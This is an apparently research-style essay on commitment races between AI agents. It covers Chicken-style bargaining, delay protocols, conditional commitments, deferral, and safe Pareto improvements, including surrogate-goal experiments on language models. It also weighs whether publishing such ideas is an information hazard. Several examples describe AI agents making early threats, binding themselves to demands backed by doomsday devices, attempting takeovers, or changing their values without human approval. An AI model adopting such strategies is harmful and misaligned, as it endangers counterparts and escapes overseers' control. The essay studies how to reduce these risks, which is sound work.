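These agents could not have learned to race, because an agent that committed alone was not bound. If agents can bind themselves alone, as in Chicken, the same kind of training might teach them to do it as early as possible. This supports the view that a system could discover the advantage of moving first without help from researchers. It also suggests that the kinds of commitment developers make available may matter more than what the system has read.

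The objection is strong for the basic idea, but weaker for the less obvious idea that an agent should bind itself before it learns about its opponent, perhaps by changing its decision theory. A model might know all about Chicken without seeing that changing its own decision theory could work like throwing away the steering wheel, a connection that is explicit in the literature on commitment races.

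It also matters when a system makes the connection, even if every sufficiently capable system eventually would. A system that works out the argument for itself has shown some ability to reason about strategy, while one that reads it in a document may understand no more than Soto's hasty agent. Publication could therefore do the most harm to systems that can bind themselves but can't yet reason well about whether they should.

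Current models may be at about that level of reasoning. CLR's informal impression is that they are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of context, although they help with some tasks. CLR thinks the range of tasks they can do may soon grow quickly. Still, its impression suggests that a model can be given the relevant material and misunderstand it. The idea of committing before others do is much easier to follow than an explanation of how two agents could change the way they bargain without weakening either side.

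That difference also gives researchers a reason to publish. If AI systems will discover the advantage of moving first anyway, keeping quiet about it achieves little, while explaining the dangers and remedies could still help. CLR defends its own work with a similar argument. It expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't sure that general progress in AI will lead them to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

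## Delays, conditions and deferral as ways to avoid committing too soon

Explaining the remedies for commitment races is a good reason to publish only if the remedies work. Most remedies proposed so far would make a clash less likely, but if only one agent adopts them, it may get a worse deal than a rival that simply commits.

### A delay before commitments bind

The Boomerang protocol, a response to Kokotajlo's post, tries to give both drivers in Chicken a last chance to catch their steering wheels. Agents register their commitments on a shared system, which might be the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The system records when each agent registered, and has to be cheaper, easier or more convincing to use than the alternatives. There are three basic rules:

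1. A commitment binds only after a fixed delay, which nobody can shorten.
2. Before the delay ends, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw its commitment. It submits the decision in a scrambled form that it can't change afterwards, and reveals it once the delay is over. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on another agent's, but only if the other commitment binds first.

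In the author's example the delay is one minute, and the drivers will meet in three.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Alice commits to driving straight, which will bind her at 1:01. |
| 0:02 | Bob, who hasn't yet noticed, makes the same commitment, which will bind him at 1:02. |
| 0:53 | Bob secretly submits his decision: if Alice keeps her commitment, he withdraws his. |
| 0:55 | Alice secretly submits hers: she keeps her commitment. |
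| 1:04–1:07 | Both reveal their decisions. Alice drives straight and Bob swerves. |

With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, Bob's conditional decision gets him 1 if Alice withdraws and −1 if she doesn't. Keeping his commitment regardless would get him 1 or −10 in the same two cases. So he has reason to be stubborn only if it can influence Alice, and the second rule is meant to prevent that by letting her cancel his commitment if he tells her early that he won't withdraw.

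Several details are meant to prevent new races. Agents can't end the delay early, because they would race to do so. An agent that submits its decision immediately hints that it won't withdraw, so the author suggests accepting decisions only after part of the delay has passed. The aim is a single race at the very start, after which speed gives no advantage.

That race may still have a poor result, since both drivers committed with almost no thought. In the author's example, Bob gets −20 because he swerves into a shrubbery and ruins his paintwork, and Alice gets 10. They would do better if both stopped and Bob paid Alice a little and publicly admitted that she was the braver driver. She would then get 11 and he would get −1. But Alice won't give up her commitment unless she is sure Bob will do his part. A fourth rule therefore lets Bob offer her the right to make her decision depend on a commitment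 he makes later. She can refuse and hold out for a better offer, perhaps until it is too late for Bob to make another. The author would set a deadline for offers, so that both drivers know which one is the last.

A commenter objected that whoever commits first would prefer a commitment nobody can revoke. But Alice loses nothing by using the system, because her commitment binds before Bob's and his decision can't sway her. This is right as long as Bob has to use the system too. If he can throw out a real steering wheel at 0:30, Alice will have to withdraw, and Bob will know that she can.

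Boomerang would work well against the delays in verification that worry the Center on Long-Term Risk. If agents need ten days to verify each other's commitments, a delay of more than ten days before commitments become binding lets them discover any clash in time. But Boomerang doesn't make anyone wait before making a claim. If whoever registers second always withdraws, Alice does better on average by registering now than by waiting, unless she is certain that Bob has already registered. So agents that understood Boomerang would probably make claims even sooner, though those claims would do much less harm.

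The other side needs to use the system, though it doesn't need to have read anything about commitment races. The author considers getting the other side to use it the hardest part. A few important players might join first and others follow. Members could penalise anyone who commits elsewhere, though each would rather leave that burden to the rest. Starting early would help, before anyone knows that they will be strong enough to do better without the rules.

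Two other problems remain unsolved. An agent could publicly announce its decision and pay a reliable third party to submit it, which would make the announcement believable without technically revealing the submission. It could also build a reputation for never withdrawing. Making all agents anonymous would prevent this but would also destroy good reputations.

### Commitments with conditions

Conditional commitments work best when agents already agree on what they want. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, US states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the member states hold a majority of all electoral votes. A state that joins early risks little, because nothing changes until enough others have joined. Similarly, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can commit to cooperating if and only if the other agent has made the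 same commitment. If the other agent has never heard of such commitments, both defect, as they would have anyway.

Conditions can also help agents share private information. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study agents that can choose the conditions under which they reveal it. A weak agent might, for example, admit its weakness only to a counterpart that had committed not to exploit it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain assumptions, such agents can reach efficient outcomes without a mediator, including in some cases where unconditional disclosure would not be enough.

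In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes these collective action problems from bargaining problems, where several outcomes would be efficient and each agent prefers a different one. In Chicken, which is a bargaining problem, a conditional commitment such as "I'll drive straight unless you have committed to it first" may prevent a crash, but each driver still wants to commit first. Such a commitment also works only in simple games, because an agent has to know which commitments others might make before it can define what it means to commit second.

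A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed a more general condition, under which an agent could commit early to agreeing on a model of the world with whomever it meets, using the best information they have by then, and to applying some bargaining solution to that model. The agent would lose nothing by continuing to learn, because the deal would depend on its later beliefs. But the agents would still need to accept the same solution. Alice and Bob agreed completely about the facts of their dispute but still clashed because they favoured different formulas.

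Kokotajlo thought this might be a reasonable commitment but asked what would happen with an otherwise cooperative agent that didn't want to agree on a model. The commenter suggested adding an exception for any counterpart whose reasons persuaded a trusted "deliberation module". Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided the module reasoned from general principles and not from what seemed advantageous, since the latter could make it a bully or a coward. He still wanted a stronger argument that the commitment was safe.

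Another commenter suggested that the agent adopt its best definition of bullying and its best punishment, but reserve the right to reconsider if someone raised a point that was new to it. The commenter then saw that a counterpart could get round this by making an offer that lapses after ten steps of computation, which would force the agent to rely on answers it had worked out in advance. The agent could apologise to and compensate anyone it punished by mistake, but a counterpart that had simulated only the agent's first hundred steps would never find out about this.

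These clauses also take thought to write, and a commitment race pushes agents to commit before they have thought much. Kokotajlo makes this point about haste in *The Commitment Races problem*, replying to the objection that no AI would be stupid enough to make commitments whose dangers even a human can see. He adds that even an AI wiser than its designers could make mistakes they hadn't anticipated. Publishing well-chosen exceptions would help, because a hurried agent could copy them. Someone would still have to make sure the agent used them, and they might have undiscovered flaws.

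The second difficulty is worse because more thought doesn't remove it. DiGiovanni warns that if an agent makes an exception for incompatible demands, others may demand more.

This could lead Alice to leave the exception out, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a chance c that Bob has already committed to 60% without seeing her commitment. Otherwise, he will read hers before choosing his demand.

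- If Alice demands 60% without exceptions, she gets nothing from a Bob who has already committed and 60% from one who hasn't.
- If she gives way to any incompatible demand, she gets 40% from a Bob who has already committed. One who hasn't can demand 95%, which leaves her 5%.

The exception is worth having only if c is above about 0.58, so an agent could be quite worried about a clash and still prefer the crude commitment.

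Alice seems to do better with a narrower exception, giving way only if Bob committed before he could have seen her commitment. She then gets 40% or 60%, so she appears to lose nothing by it. But this is much the same as the exception that undermined the argument of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*. If agents like Alice are common, Bob gains by committing blindly, and he might as well demand 95%. She could refuse to give way to blind demands above, say, 65%, but she would have to choose that limit in advance and would still clash with anyone who exceeded it.

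Conditions like these protect Alice from a clash even if Bob has never thought about commitment races, but they protect her share only if Bob doesn't know how to exploit them or has accepted similar conditions himself. DiGiovanni concludes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* that conditional commitments can keep agents from neglecting basic possibilities, but don't remove the incentive to avoid being influenced by the other side's demand.

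### Deciding only part of the question

An agent that fears committing second could settle a few points early and leave the rest open. DiGiovanni's examples of partial commitments include training a successor to follow a particular decision theory, and putting strong norms of impartiality into an AI behaviour specification that outsiders can audit.

The effect of committing to a minimum share depends on how high the minimum is. If Alice and Bob each refuse to accept less than 40%, they still have 20% to bargain over. If each refuses less than 50%, only an even split would work, and at 51% no deal is possible. A low minimum therefore gives Alice some protection without ruling out many deals. It protects her even if only she has read about commitment races, because Bob can't get more than 60%, and if he learns of her minimum in time, he has no reason to demand more.

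If Alice's counterpart doesn't learn of her minimum in time, even a modest one can cause a clash. Alice can also expect to do better with a higher minimum, so the pressure to commit first now applies to the choice of minimum. A partial commitment slows the race only if she is content to rule out the worst deals and leave the better ones to later bargaining.

Some commitments that look partial also settle almost everything. An instruction to follow a decision theory may not specify any demand, but like an updateless policy, it could determine what the successor does in every dispute. A norm of impartiality leaves more open. Both of the formulas that divided Alice and Bob are impartial, so the successor could choose between them after hearing the other side's reasons.

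### Leaving the decision to a wiser agent

Developers could also leave the bargaining strategy to later AI systems that understand the problem better. DiGiovanni recommends this once safeguards are in place. Kokotajlo agrees, and adds that early AI systems could do the same with their successors.

Deferring still requires deciding what kind of agent to trust. Kokotajlo doubts that any simple decision theory would handle many different agents learning about one another and changing themselves. He suggests starting with a wise and virtuous person, imagining them without their remaining faults, and giving them a secure simulated home, good tools and perhaps copies of themselves to consult. This person could use decision theory where it helped, ignore it elsewhere, and learn from history, since people have long lived with binding oaths and conflicting ideas of fairness.

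Wei Dai was less reassured by human judgement. People often give in to threats, including empty ones, and governments quite often negotiate with terrorists. AI systems that learned from people or deferred to them might be no better, and might do worse against threats unlike any that humans have faced. Dai would prefer to understand how people become less confused about such questions, and to teach an AI to do the same. But he suspected that if decision theory has no simple solution, this understanding probably won't be simple either.

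Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He thought that if AI did lead to a terrible conflict, there was a good chance the systems involved would have been deferring to humans. Even so, he expected AI systems with only human-level bargaining skill to squabble a little, set up some norms and eventually form a stable society.

Deferral also takes time, which rivals may not allow. DiGiovanni notes in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* that AI systems could become powerful enough for high-stakes bargaining before they are very good at it. The April 2025 post on commitment races describes only two deadlines for an agent that bargains with distant agents by simulating them, and treats neither as urgent. The agent must commit before it reads the others' commitments, and before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that they can no longer simulate it. But two companies' AI systems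 negotiating over the same computing power wouldn't have to simulate each other to find out what the other had done.

A developer who defers alone will probably avoid a war but may get a worse deal. In Chicken, Alice's successor can still swerve if Bob has committed, and lose only 1. Dai fears that the loss could be much larger in practice, because a superintelligent exploiter could go beyond taking a share of the resource and demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over. A developer who believed this would find it hard to wait while a rival was free to commit.

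### Learning without studying one's enemies

An agent that waits can still be influenced by what it learns, as Soto's hasty agent feared. Kokotajlo suggests that the agent cautiously modify itself to put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to, while it keeps studying the world, cooperation and even commitment races in general. Once it had found and adopted a bargaining strategy with good properties, it could consider those hostile commitments more closely. Of all the proposals, this one would most directly let the agent commit later and with more knowledge.

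The restriction is a sort of blindfold, so it won't discourage Bob from committing early unless he knows about it. Alice can adopt it without his agreement, but doing so is much safer if he can verify it and understands what it means.

It may also be hard to keep to. The April 2025 post's author came to worry that an agent would accidentally imagine another accurately enough to be influenced by it, and for a time put the chance that the solution worked at 75%. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post had similarly proposed that agents bargaining when they can only predict each other should become extremely intelligent and think very carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo replied that the rule was plausibly good, but that not every AI would follow it, and that thinking about this kind of bargaining is in some sense already taking part in it.

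A language model would start with a further handicap. Its training data is full of bullies, threats and games of Chicken, so it can't put off learning that hostile agents exist or that some commit early. It could still put off working out what a particular rival will demand, and a developer could help by not asking for that prediction until the model had settled on a strategy.

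## Safe Pareto improvements and the pressure to adopt them early

Delays, conditions and deferral all require an agent to hold something back, which a rival can exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now favours a remedy called the safe Pareto improvement (SPI), which leaves each side's demands unchanged but makes a clash between them less destructive, so nobody ends up worse off than under their original strategies. But an SPI is itself a commitment, and CLR gives some reasons for making it early.

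### Two ways to make a clash less destructive

One form of SPI is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research list, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob can prepare for such a threat by giving his agent the added goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If the agent gives this goal exactly the same weight as preventing the adverts, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent refuses and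 she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on adverts, and Bob loses nothing.

Some invented numbers show how exact the match has to be. Suppose Bob's departure is worth $500 to Alice and costs him $500. The adverts would cost him $1,000, carrying out either threat would cost Alice $100, and his agent gives in 40% of the time. Alice expects to gain $140 from either threat, while Bob's expected loss falls from $800 to $200 if she threatens to burn money. But if the agent gave in to that threat only 39% of the time, Alice would expect $134 from it and go back to threatening adverts. CLR therefore describes an agent that cares slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one. If such an agent gave in to the threat to burn money 41% of the time, Alice would expect $146 from it and prefer it to threatening adverts.

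The other main form is a renegotiation program. In an example from *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, agents A and B negotiate over the values of a successor. A's program demands a 50% share whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

If both use renegotiation programs, A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But when the demands clash, each proposes that they both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and they do so because the proposals match. Against an agent without such a program, each acts as it originally would have. Two AI systems fighting for control is still a terrible outcome, but both prefer it to the use of doomsday devices. CLR mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

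### When an SPI exists

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, study players who send representatives to play a game for them. The players can tell their representatives to consider only some of the available moves, and to value outcomes differently from the players themselves. Nobody has to estimate how the representatives will play. The theory relies instead on two assumptions, which Oesterheld and Conitzer restate in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025):

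- If some move is worse than another whatever the other side does, removing it won't change how the representatives play.
- If two games have the same structure of incentives, the representatives will play them in the same way.

Given these assumptions, one game is an SPI on another if each possible outcome of the original corresponds to an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding such a game is NP-complete in one setting, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

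*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Driver B has an extra move, conceding, which gives A 8 and B 0. B would never choose it, because swerving always gives him a higher payoff. Before they play, the drivers agree that each will secretly write down "straight" or "swerve", and they bind themselves to a plan for each pair of answers. The table gives A's payoff first.

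| What they write | Ordinary game | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "straight" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A "straight", B "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A "swerve", B "straight" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If A writes "straight" and B writes "swerve", B concedes and A pays him 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "straight", they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. The agreement keeps some risk of a crash so that every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, which gives each driver exactly the same reasons as before to be stubborn or to give way. They should therefore write down whatever they would have done without the agreement.

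To see how often such agreements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. SPIs were considerably more common and worth more when players could promise to burn some of their own winnings, and especially when they could promise to pay each other. But payments also made it harder to agree on which SPI to use, since the players could argue over who should pay.

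Their theorems imply that Chicken with the payoffs used earlier has no SPI of this sort, even with payments. Every outcome except a crash already gives the drivers the highest possible combined payoff, so neither can improve on those outcomes without the other losing. Making only the crash less harmful would change the drivers' incentives.

A bet with an outsider can avoid this problem if the payoffs are in money. The drivers agree that if both write "straight", they will both swerve and each pay 10 to the holder of a security, which they sell in advance. A buyer who expects each driver to write "straight" one time in ten will pay up to 0.2 for the security, so each driver gains 0.1 whatever happens. But the drivers must make no other commitments before the sale, or one of them could raise the price by first binding himself to write "straight".

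### Whether each agent would choose one

Even if everyone would gain from a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), each agent still has to want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that choose whatever looks best given their beliefs about what the others will do. The agents simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code.

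In their example, two AI assistants, one working for Alice and the other for Bob, have to agree on a meeting time.

| Meeting time | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant may insist on its own side's favourite slot because it is confident that the other will give way, and then there is no meeting. Renegotiation programs would detect the clash and fall back on slot 3.

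DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent will always prefer some renegotiation program to its original one if it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, and if it chooses to renegotiate when otherwise indifferent. Under similar assumptions, each agent will accept a fallback that gives everyone at least the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient deal. A deal is efficient if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In the meeting example, that lowest payoff is 1 each, so the meeting takes place in slot 3. In Chicken with the earlier payoffs, the fallback would limit each driver's loss to 1, provided the drivers could replace the crash with an outcome in which each lost about that much.

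This fallback leaves each party exactly as well off as if it had given in completely. CLR explains that a more generous fallback would reward Bob for causing a clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation can't guarantee anything better, because an agent that still hopes for its ideal deal may turn down every other improvement.

CLR wants to relax several of the assumptions behind these results. The most important one for commitment races is that everyone commits at the same time, since in a race each agent tries to influence the others by committing first. CLR reports that in unpublished work the core argument doesn't seem to need this assumption, but it has not yet checked this precisely.

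The assumption about punishment may also fail. An agent that fears exploitation might ignore the details of other programs and bargain harder against anyone who uses SPIs. The agents must also be able to verify what each other's programs would have done in different circumstances. One of the paper's algorithms also offers its fallback unconditionally, and CLR says this invites exploitation but is probably easy to fix.

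### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money just as they would to ordinary threats. They tested four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 further on examples of the right responses.
- A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary threat, and respond to the translation. The last prompt didn't mention surrogate goals.
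- A variant of the three-step method used a fine-tuned model for the translation.

GPT-4 drafted 101 scenarios for the test, which the researchers selected and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The scenarios also had versions with pointless threats, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the modified model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the ordinary one.

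In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write longer prompts to correct both problems and get sensible baseline behaviour.

Fine-tuning matched the two responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt much worse. The researchers also tried 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Ideally, the surrogate goal would have made no difference in these scenarios.

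| Method | Change in behaviour without a threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects overall. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected.

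This is good evidence that developers could give a language model something like a surrogate goal. The models are old, though, and they could only give in or refuse. Nobody played Alice, so the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would switch to burning money. To switch, she would have to believe that Bob's agent really cared about money being burned, and Bob could remove prompts much more easily than he could retrain a model. A one-point difference was enough to change Alice's mind in the invented example, but with 20 samples per threat the researchers couldn't have detected a difference that small in any particular scenario, and a real threatener might not detect it either.

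### Reasons to adopt an SPI first

CLR argues for working on SPIs now mostly to prevent hasty commitments. DiGiovanni's main worry in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* is "lock-out", the possibility that an earlier commitment will have ruled out SPIs by the time AI systems are capable enough to use them.

In his example, developers strictly forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach a human, and thinks this would add very little risk. But the AI would have to judge correctly that its new goal was a surrogate goal and that nobody was left to ask.

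So far, CLR is asking developers and AI systems to commit to less. But its agenda also gives two reasons why an SPI may have to come early. If agents have less reason to take part in an SPI once another agent has moved first, moving second could lose the chance of one. And surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

The order in which Bob trains his agent could matter. Suppose he first trains it never to leave the market under threat and adds the surrogate goal later, as he had always planned. He loses nothing by making it stubborn, because he knows that by the time Alice makes a threat, she will only be burning her own money. Alice then has a reason to ignore the surrogate goal and go on threatening adverts, so that Bob does lose something by being stubborn. If the agent had the surrogate goal from the start, it would mind the burned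 money as much as the adverts when it decided how stubborn to be, so it would have no reason to be more stubborn than it would be without that goal.

A developer who accepted this could put off other commitments until the surrogate goal was ready, or could rush the surrogate goal. Waiting does little harm if no rival is in a hurry to commit. But if Alice is about to bind herself to running adverts whenever Bob refuses, a surrogate goal that she learns about afterwards won't deflect the threat. In a faster race, Bob needs his surrogate goal sooner and has less time to check that it works.

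CLR isn't sure that surrogate goals have to come first. It would treat their timing as a priority if the assumptions behind renegotiation turned out to be dubious and surrogate goals didn't depend on them. For now it mainly asks companies to keep the option open when this takes little effort. It puts less emphasis on adopting SPIs early, partly because asking for that would be more controversial. CLR's current advice to companies should therefore delay more commitments than it hastens.

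Training AIs to be wary of commitments could also delay ones that are better made early, as DiGiovanni has warned. An AI trained to distrust every irreversible step might put off adopting a surrogate goal until its rivals had fixed their threats. CLR therefore plans to look for clear mistakes and leave broad bargaining habits alone. It plans to test whether models make rash commitments, including ones that a user asks for, whether they misunderstand what an SPI is, and whether they neglect to look into SPIs before a high-stakes decision when they have enough time and the right tools. CLR expects clear failures in only a small fraction of bargaining prompts, and doesn't know how far results from today's models will apply to later ones.

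Adding good material on SPIs to training data could encourage or discourage premature commitments, depending on its wording. The same theory supports both "Adopt a surrogate goal before you make any other commitment", which encourages a model to hurry, and "Don't fix a demand until you have looked for a fallback", which encourages it to wait. Stories like those Tice and colleagues added to training data might be safer than slogans if they showed a system arranging a fallback while leaving its demand open. CLR admits that simple measures may not do much good if most of the danger comes from the general dynamics of commitment races.

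### When protection encourages bigger demands

An agent that expects an SPI to protect it may demand more, just as an insured driver may take less care. Economists call this moral hazard. In the scheduling example, suppose that without a fallback Bob's assistant would give way, because Bob would lose 1 by missing the meeting. Alice then gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If Bob can count on slot 3 as a fallback, he gets 1 even when they clash, so his assistant may as well insist on slot 2. They end up in slot 3, and Alice gets 1 instead of 3, so she would have been better off refusing the SPI.

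A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is safe only relative to the strategies agents bring to it, and the prospect of an SPI can change those strategies. CLR proposes two conditions that agents might impose on each other to prevent such changes, though it calls the definitions provisional.

Participation independence requires an agent to demand the same as it would have if its counterpart hadn't taken part. Alice would offer the fallback only if Bob's program would also insist on slot 2 against a version of her that didn't offer it. This prevents Bob from demanding more just because she offers it. When everyone submits programs at the same time, the simplest renegotiation programs meet this condition automatically.

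But Bob can meet it and still take advantage of her. If he expects Alice to take part, he can commit to demanding slot 2 whether she does or not. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring him to demand what he would have demanded if he had known in advance that she wouldn't take part. In CLR's example, an agent demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known the counterpart would stay out.

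This stricter condition is much harder to check, because Alice would have to know what Bob would have done if he had believed something else, perhaps years earlier. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to use surrogate goals in 20 years and, because of that plan, makes many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train AI systems. Some researchers think the condition is important, but CLR says the precise argument for it is unclear.

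One good argument is that an SPI can increase the average damage from clashes if some counterparts never take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an SPI removes 80% of the damage from a clash, but that expecting it makes agents demand more and doubles the chance of a clash from 10% to 20%. If every counterpart takes part, the average damage still falls by 60%. If more than three in eight stay out, the average damage rises, because clashes with them are as destructive as before and twice as frequent. An agent that met the stricter condition wouldn't have raised its demand.

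Recommending SPIs could encourage premature commitments, probably most directly by reassuring developers. A developer who reads that AI conflict has a remedy may become less afraid of binding a system to a high demand, even though no rival has yet agreed to use the remedy. Any safeguard could have this effect, but SPIs are particularly prone to it because they work by making conflict less harmful.

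### An early SPI compared with an early threat

An early threat benefits the side that makes it because the other side gives way. The SPIs that CLR favours leave each side's bargaining power unchanged, so Alice has much less reason to rush to pre-empt Bob's surrogate goal than to pre-empt his threat.

Mistakes are also less harmful with SPIs than with threats. If two agents make incompatible threats, those threats cause the conflict. If they adopt renegotiation programs that propose different fallbacks, each returns to its original program, so they are no worse off than if neither had tried. The original programs could still set off a doomsday device, but the failed SPI wouldn't have caused it.

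Some competition over SPIs remains, because agents may prefer different ones and could gain by committing first to their favourite. This is the ordinary bargaining problem, except that the agents stand to lose only the improvement the SPI would have brought.

An SPI also doesn't require an agent to decide early what to demand. It has to work whatever the original strategies were, so Bob can commit to attaching a fallback to any program he later chooses. This would be a partial commitment like those DiGiovanni describes in his model of AI bargaining. The published examples could mislead a hasty reader because they combine the fallback with a fixed demand. An AI system that copied B's program would protect itself against the worst clash, but it would also commit itself to demanding 80% and to triggering a doomsday device against anyone without a similar program.

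It is unclear why an agent that can bind itself this firmly would settle for an SPI. Oesterheld has described this as a gap in the justification for SPIs, because showing that an SPI beats some default strategy doesn't show that it beats every other strategy an agent might choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by allowing any program as the starting point, but their result depends on the assumptions about punishment and timing. If Bob can make Alice believe in a surrogate goal, he may also be able to make her believe that his agent will never give in, so tools for making surrogate goals credible could also help someone who wanted to make threats.

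Recommending safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) may well cause some agents to commit earlier. Committing early only to a fallback is much less dangerous than making an early threat, and is often desirable. The danger comes from the demand that accompanies the fallback. An agent that adopts an SPI early should leave its demand open, and later choose it as if the other side might refuse to take part in the SPI.

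## Whether to publish, withhold or fund this research

The lessons that might make a reader commit too early can be true. Committing first wins some games of Chicken, and surrogate goals may have to come before other commitments. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He sorts such hazards into types but doesn't estimate how serious they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge.

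### What sort of hazard it is

An idea hazard arises when a general idea can cause harm without detailed instructions. One of Bostrom's examples is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, from which a capable developer can work out the rest. "Bind yourself before the other side does" is the same sort of idea, because a developer who already knows how to bind an AI system would need little more than that sentence to act on it.

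The idea has been in print since at least 1960, when Schelling's book came out, so nobody can keep it secret. But Bostrom warns that drawing attention to a known idea can still do harm. An adversary has countless methods to choose from, and experts who publicly discuss the most dangerous ones shorten the search. Most AI developers aren't looking for ways to do harm, but they do have to choose how their systems will negotiate. Some may not connect Schelling's book with that choice until they read a post about commitment races.

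Bostrom also describes a "commitment hazard", the risk that learning something will make an agent less able to commit credibly. This is nearly the opposite of the worry about premature commitments. In his version of Chicken, a driver wears a blindfold so that he can't see how close the other car is and can't reliably swerve at the last moment. His opponent should then give way. If the driver could see, he would lose this advantage.

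Another of his examples, from Schelling, is that a country can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, but it can threaten to do something that makes one slightly more likely. That threat works because nobody is sure how leaders would behave in a crisis, and information that showed how they would behave would weaken the threat.

Whether this is bad depends on whose commitment becomes weaker. Bostrom says that the police learning a criminal's location is a hazard only from the criminal's point of view. Similarly, research that helped AI systems tell which threats a rival would carry out would be bad for bullies who bluff and good for their victims. But an agent that understands commitment hazards also has a reason to bind itself before it learns more. Soto's hasty agent was avoiding a commitment hazard when it pressed the button after three seconds' thought.

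Trying to suppress the idea could make things worse. Bostrom says that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If AI safety researchers asked forums to delete old posts about commitment races, curious readers might conclude that early commitment works very well. A researcher who quietly chooses another subject doesn't attract that kind of attention. Bostrom thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist.

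### What models of technology races can tell us

The most closely related mathematical work is about races to build a dangerous technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

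The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for two teams so hostile that each thinks the other's success is as bad as a disaster.

| Maximum capability | Teams know neither capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about either side's capability, because they can't tell whether cutting safety will help them. When both capabilities are known, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Even so, less hostile teams can be safer with this knowledge than if each knew only its own capability. For example, if each team values a rival's success half as much as its own and the maximum capability is 0.5, the risk is 67% when both capabilities are known and 78% when each team knows only its own.

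*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model. Armstrong and colleagues assume the state with the higher score always wins. In the newer model, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how strongly a lead affects the outcome. If m is 0, both states are equally likely to win, however large the lead.

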